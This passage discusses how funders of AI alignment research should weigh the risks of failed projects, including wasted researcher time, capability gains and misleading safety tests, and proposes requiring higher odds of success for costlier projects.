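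Failed alignment projects can do harm. A company may conclude from a weak test that a dangerous model is safe. Research meant to improve safety can also make AI more capable. The company AE Studio, for example, looks for neglected methods that improve both alignment and capabilities, since developers would be more willing to adopt them. That argument is reasonable, but a funder that fears rapid AI progress should count the gain in capabilities as a drawback.

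The most common harm from funding a hopeless agenda is probably wasted talent. When money is plentiful, able researchers are the scarce resource, and someone who works on a hopeless agenda for three years can't use that time for a better one. A funder should therefore consider how much of researchers' time a grant will use, as well as its cost. A $2 million grant for computing power may do the field less harm than a $500,000 grant that leads four of the field's best theorists to work on a hopeless agenda.

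Generous funding, like a lottery, also attracts weaker proposals, which leave the few grantmakers less time to find the good ones.

A sensible compromise is to require a higher chance of success from projects whose failure could do more damage. The funder could approve six months of Team C's work on a lemma at a 5% chance of success, because the work is cheap, would occupy only two people, and is unlikely to make AI more capable. The funder should require much better odds before paying fifty researchers to follow the theory or supporting any project that could speed up dangerous capabilities.
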